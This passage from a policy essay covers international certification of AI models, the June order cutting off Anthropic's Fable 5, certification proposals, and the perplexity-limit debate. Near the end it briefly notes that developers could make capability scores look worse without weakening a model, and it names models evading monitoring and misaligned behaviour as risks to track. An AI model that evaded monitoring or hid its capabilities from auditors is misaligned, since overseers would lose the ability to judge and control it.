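Officials used the episode to promote the package of measures that contains the Act. Virkkunen said it "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and urged swift adoption of measures to reduce dependence, according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The European Parliament debated the package the next day. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, mentions the order in its account of the debate, alongside American sanctions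 on International Criminal Court judges. The reported remarks were about sovereignty in general and did not defend any particular clause of the Act.

The order nevertheless supports one of the main arguments for the Act. The Centre for European Reform (2026) describes excluding foreign companies as a way to reduce the risk of foreign snooping or a "kill switch", and in June Europeans saw a foreign government cut off a service overnight. The order would also count against the United States if the Commission assessed whether American companies could qualify for level 3. But a European-owned cloud would not by itself have kept Fable 5 running. Anthropic would first have had to give the operator a copy of the model, as Google gives its software to S3NS, and the order also restricted exports of the model.

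Christakis disputed the kill-switch description in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a misguided response to a real security problem and should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe. The loss of access within the United States supports his argument. But a hospital that loses a service has the same problem regardless of the US government's intent.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. A contract might bring compensation after a shutdown, but it would not give an American company the right to ignore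 a US export order.

### A certifier without a model to test

No government had certified Fable 5, so the order's consequences for certification can only be inferred from what happened to users and testers. If a German laboratory had certified the model on 9 June, by 12 June it could no longer have repeated a test or checked Amazon's report, because Fable 5 runs on servers that its developer controls. A laboratory can keep a certified meter gateway or a downloaded open-weight model and go on testing it, whatever another government decides.

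The German certificate would also have been out of date when the model returned, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards. Under Common Criteria rules, a major change can require a new evaluation. CAISI had tested the new classifier before 1 July, while the German laboratory would have had to begin then. Anthropic names no foreign government among the testers of the new version, although the British institute had tested the old one.

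The wait for Mythos 5 would have been longer. Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its most powerful model. On 1 July, the day after the legal restriction ended, the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

A foreign tester can also lose access without a government order. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before the September release, although similar American organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times, says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The reason is unknown, so blaming the June order would be a guess. OpenAI had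 let the institute test GPT-6 Astra shortly before, which suggests access depends on each developer's decision.

### One government's finding, every country's access

If Kessler's account is accurate, a safety assessment by one government made a product unavailable in every country. The British institute's pre-release tests had no legal effect on that decision, and a formal British certificate would have had none either. A certificate can allow a company to sell a model but cannot oblige it to break its home country's law. The United States also made the decision to restore access, and no foreign government is known to have had a formal part in it.

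This makes recognition between governments unequal. The EU can bar an American model from the European market, but the United States can stop the developer from supplying it anywhere, and a promise to accept each other's certificates would not limit that power.

Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider mapping which of their users are foreign nationals. If developers and their customers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off foreign users alone, and the government would face much less pressure at home to withdraw it.

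## Proposals for international AI safety certification

No agreement yet obliges one government to accept another's finding that an AI model is safe. Researchers have proposed that an international body could certify countries, that national institutes could accept one another's test results, or that a single international assessor could test models for everyone. Any of these would spare developers some repeated testing and give governments that cannot test advanced models something to rely on.

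### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries for how well they regulate their own AI developers. The proposal is partly modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' laws against money laundering but does not inspect individual banks. If Canada applied, the IAIO would check whether Canadian rules met an agreed minimum standard and whether the regulator enforced them. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems.

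The Canadian regulator would test Canadian models or supervise the testing, so model weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests could stay in Canada. Trager and colleagues see this as an advantage over international inspection, because countries with leading developers worry that their technology will spread. A country without the expertise to test models could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly.

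Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from a country that failed certification, and could also stop selling that country AI chips. Suppose Brazil is certified and a company there designs car parts with a model from an uncertified country. Read literally, the proposal would require other members to refuse the parts. Members might have to write such bans into their laws to keep their own certificates. Sanctions normally fail because countries don't act together to enforce them, but bans written into law would be enforced unless members acted together to avoid it.

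This trade sanction is clever but hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell which model helped design a car part, so the ban would depend on the exporter's paperwork. Members could hardly use it against the United States, because they would lose access to many of the best models. The ban would also need an exception under trade law, which the proposal discusses in an appendix.

An earlier proposal for a body of the same name, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), predicted that governments would be reluctant to hand over decisions in such a sensitive area. It therefore proposed that the organisation start as a forum for discussion. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major countries could start the regime and use their trade policies to bring in the rest. The Common Criteria arrangement also grew from a few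 founders, but joining it was much easier because members didn't have to give up trade with anyone.

The IAIO would judge each country's regulator, so a Chinese-owned developer in Canada would in principle be as acceptable as a Canadian-owned one. Members could still add a sovereignty clause to the minimum standard by requiring regulators to refuse developers controlled from certain countries. They could also vote against a rival country's certificate for political reasons. To reduce that risk, Trager and colleagues want a board that represents countries with and without leading developers, as well as technical experts and civil society.

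### Accepting another institute's evaluation

Mutual recognition between national institutes would need no new organisation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring recognition of results. The subjects it lists for common protocols include risk categories, test conditions and the presentation of results. The Common Criteria members' trouble with inconsistent evaluations suggests that this order is sensible.

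Developers would have good reason to support recognition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that they won't want to arrange access differently for each institute or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. Institutes could also specialise. Britain might test whether a model helps with biological weapons while Japan studied its internal workings, and each could use the other's findings.

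Under such an agreement, one institute would test the model and the others would read its report. The testing institute might see the weights, but often it would only need to send the model questions. How much the other institutes could learn from the report is uncertain, because the developer might remove evidence from it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might have helped competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. A foreign institute reading the report would therefore know METR's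 conclusions and roughly what was missing, but could not check the reasoning.

More evaluators with direct access would reduce this problem. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to admit evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If those organisations came from different countries, each government could consult an evaluator it already trusted. But each additional evaluator could also leak the company's secrets.

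A failed evaluation would have only the consequences that each country's law provided. The British institute cannot block a release, while the EU can demand changes or impose fines. Recognition agreements usually cover passes, so a developer that failed in London could try again in Singapore unless the institutes had promised to share failures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a stronger arrangement, a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold. The network could also pause development of those models, which would make it close to a joint regulator.

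Smaller countries might have little influence over the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten member institutes did in the international network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. In some of the work, the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

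Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give an institute authority over it. Kenya could still accept foreign results, as consuming members of the Common Criteria arrangement do, which may be better than having none. But if the leading institutes ignored a failure that appeared only in Kiswahili, Kenya might lack the computing power or model access to prove them wrong.

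Governments could most easily add a sovereignty clause to the rules on who may test. The United States could refuse reports from any institute or contractor with Chinese owners, as the FCC does with laboratories. A clause on the developer's nationality would be more damaging, because a government that distrusted the developer might ignore even a report from a close ally.

### One assessor for every country

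The usual model for a single assessor is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *International Institutes for Advanced AI* (2023) treats inspections of large data centres as a more intrusive option than reviewing each country's regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares the evaluation of AI models with the IAEA's safeguards.

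*Keep the Future Human* (2023), one of the more detailed proposals, would have the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an agency to oversee how companies train and run AI. The chips would send usage data directly to the agency. Member countries would agree on limits to computing power and make them legally binding at home. They could get technical help, while countries that did not join would lose access to the best chips.

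The agency could check a computing limit by counting calculations, without seeing any model weights. But that count would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. To find out, the agency's staff would need access to the model and would learn the most dangerous things it could do, so governments would want a say in who those staff were. IAEA safeguards agreements already let a country refuse particular inspectors. The same right at an AI agency would amount to a sovereignty clause for individual testers, and the United States and China would probably use it to refuse each other's citizens.

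Enforcement is another weakness. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act. China and the United States both have vetoes there, and most leading AI developers are in one of those two countries. An agency on that model could find violations in either country but would struggle to act on them. National limits on computing power, backed by chip controls, would be easier to enforce if both governments had agreed to them first.

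A single assessor would remove the need to compare methods, because everyone would use the same tests. But any flaw it missed would affect every country at once.

### Ten jurisdictions and three control tests

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common technical protocols, says that without harmonised standards, differing national rules lead to duplicated assessments. Suppose ten jurisdictions each require an assessment before a model goes on sale. A developer needs ten assessments if the jurisdictions don't recognise each other's, and only one if they do. Recognition through a separate agreement between each pair of jurisdictions would take 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2), whereas a common arrangement would take one text.

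Now suppose A, B and C add a control test. The results depend on whether the test applies to the assessor or the developer, and on how the other seven respond:

| Rule in A, B and C | Assessments needed | Markets open |
|---|---|---|
| No control test | 1 | 10 |
| Assessor must be under the jurisdiction's own control; the other seven accept all results | 3, or 4 if the first must be in D | 10 |
| Same rule, but the seven accept results only from jurisdictions that accept theirs | 4 | 10 |
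| Same rule, but A, B and C count each other as home, and the seven accept all results | 1, or 2 if the first must be in D | 10 |
| Developer must be under the jurisdiction's own control | 1 | 8 for a developer from A, 7 for one from D |

In the second row, an assessment in A is valid in A and the other seven jurisdictions, so the developer needs two more, in B and C. Of the 45 pairs of jurisdictions, 21 still recognise each other's results, 21 have recognition in only one direction, and the three pairs among A, B and C have none. The common arrangement would still be one text, but its three exceptions would require at least two more assessments for each developer.

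The last row is worse for a developer. Extra assessments take time and money, but no number of them would let a company from D sell in A. A recognition agreement can't help, because the company's test results were never in dispute. A narrower rule against companies or testers from listed countries would affect this example only if one of the ten countries were on the list.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

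Governments also need to agree on what to measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a single number, perplexity. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To measure perplexity, a tester shows the model text it has not seen and records the probability *p* the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so better models score lower. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

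Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A model, unlike a firewall, could therefore be held back for performing too well. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expected new "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity fell to about 0.68 to 0.7.

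Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh. A movable limit can still delay a developer that lacks the evidence to pass it, although somebody has to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

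Loss per token is difficult to compare between companies because their models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 12 on a passage, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. Their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so a minimum of 1.0 would stop only the second, even though both predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would affect Anthropic first. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would be easy.

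The more serious objections came from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive feedback. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

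Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. An assessor who relied on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

Kaplan also expected that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. His remaining objection was that a company could make its score look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some tokens that actually occur a probability of zero.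 Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they note that Pachocki did not name such a party. A simple score would therefore still leave open the question of who may inspect the developer. An auditor who had read OpenAI's training code would know some of the company's most valuable secrets, so the US government might well insist on an American auditor.

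Kaplan wants developers to track not only loss but also a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers than loss is, but two countries would find it much harder to measure them the same way. METR's assessment covered research speed, and both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

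### How AI differs from cloud services

AI safety certificates are better suited to international recognition than cloud security certificates in one important respect. A foreign order for French hospital records harms French patients and may benefit the government that issued it. If a model helps someone create a dangerous virus, the outbreak could reach the developer's home country as easily as any other. Governments therefore share an interest in finding out what the model can do, and they can learn little about that from who owns the developer. This shared interest is weaker for cyberattacks, because a government may prefer to keep quiet about a model that can break into its rivals' networks.

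The small number of leading developers both helps and hinders recognition. A few institutes could test most of the strongest models, whereas a cloud scheme has to serve many providers of very different sizes. But a test of who controls the developer would restrict buyers more in AI than in cloud. A French ministry that rejects American cloud companies can choose among about a dozen qualified providers. If it rejected both American and Chinese AI developers, it would lose access to most of the best models. Having so few developers also gives them power over testers, since an institute that loses access to two or three companies has little left to test.

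Keeping tests secret mostly makes it harder for countries to recognize each other's certificates. Germany can publish its cloud security criteria without helping attackers much, so any foreign official can judge how strict they are. An AI safety institute can't safely publish its test questions about biological weapons, so foreign officials must either accept the result without seeing the test or join a small group that shares the questions and keeps them secret. Joint testing by a few close partners fits the second option well, but it's hard to extend to dozens of countries.

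Because AI models change quickly, agreements between countries to recognize one another's certificates are more useful but harder to negotiate. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, changed the model's safeguards within three weeks and had a newer model in September. If ten countries tested Fable 5 one after another, it might be obsolete before the last one finished. But countries can take years to qualify to issue Common Criteria certificates, and an agreement about particular AI tests would be out of date long before then.

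*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) suggests building certification around lasting criteria for how a company is run, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. Countries could recognise findings about a company's management for years at a time, but would still need fresh tests of each model.
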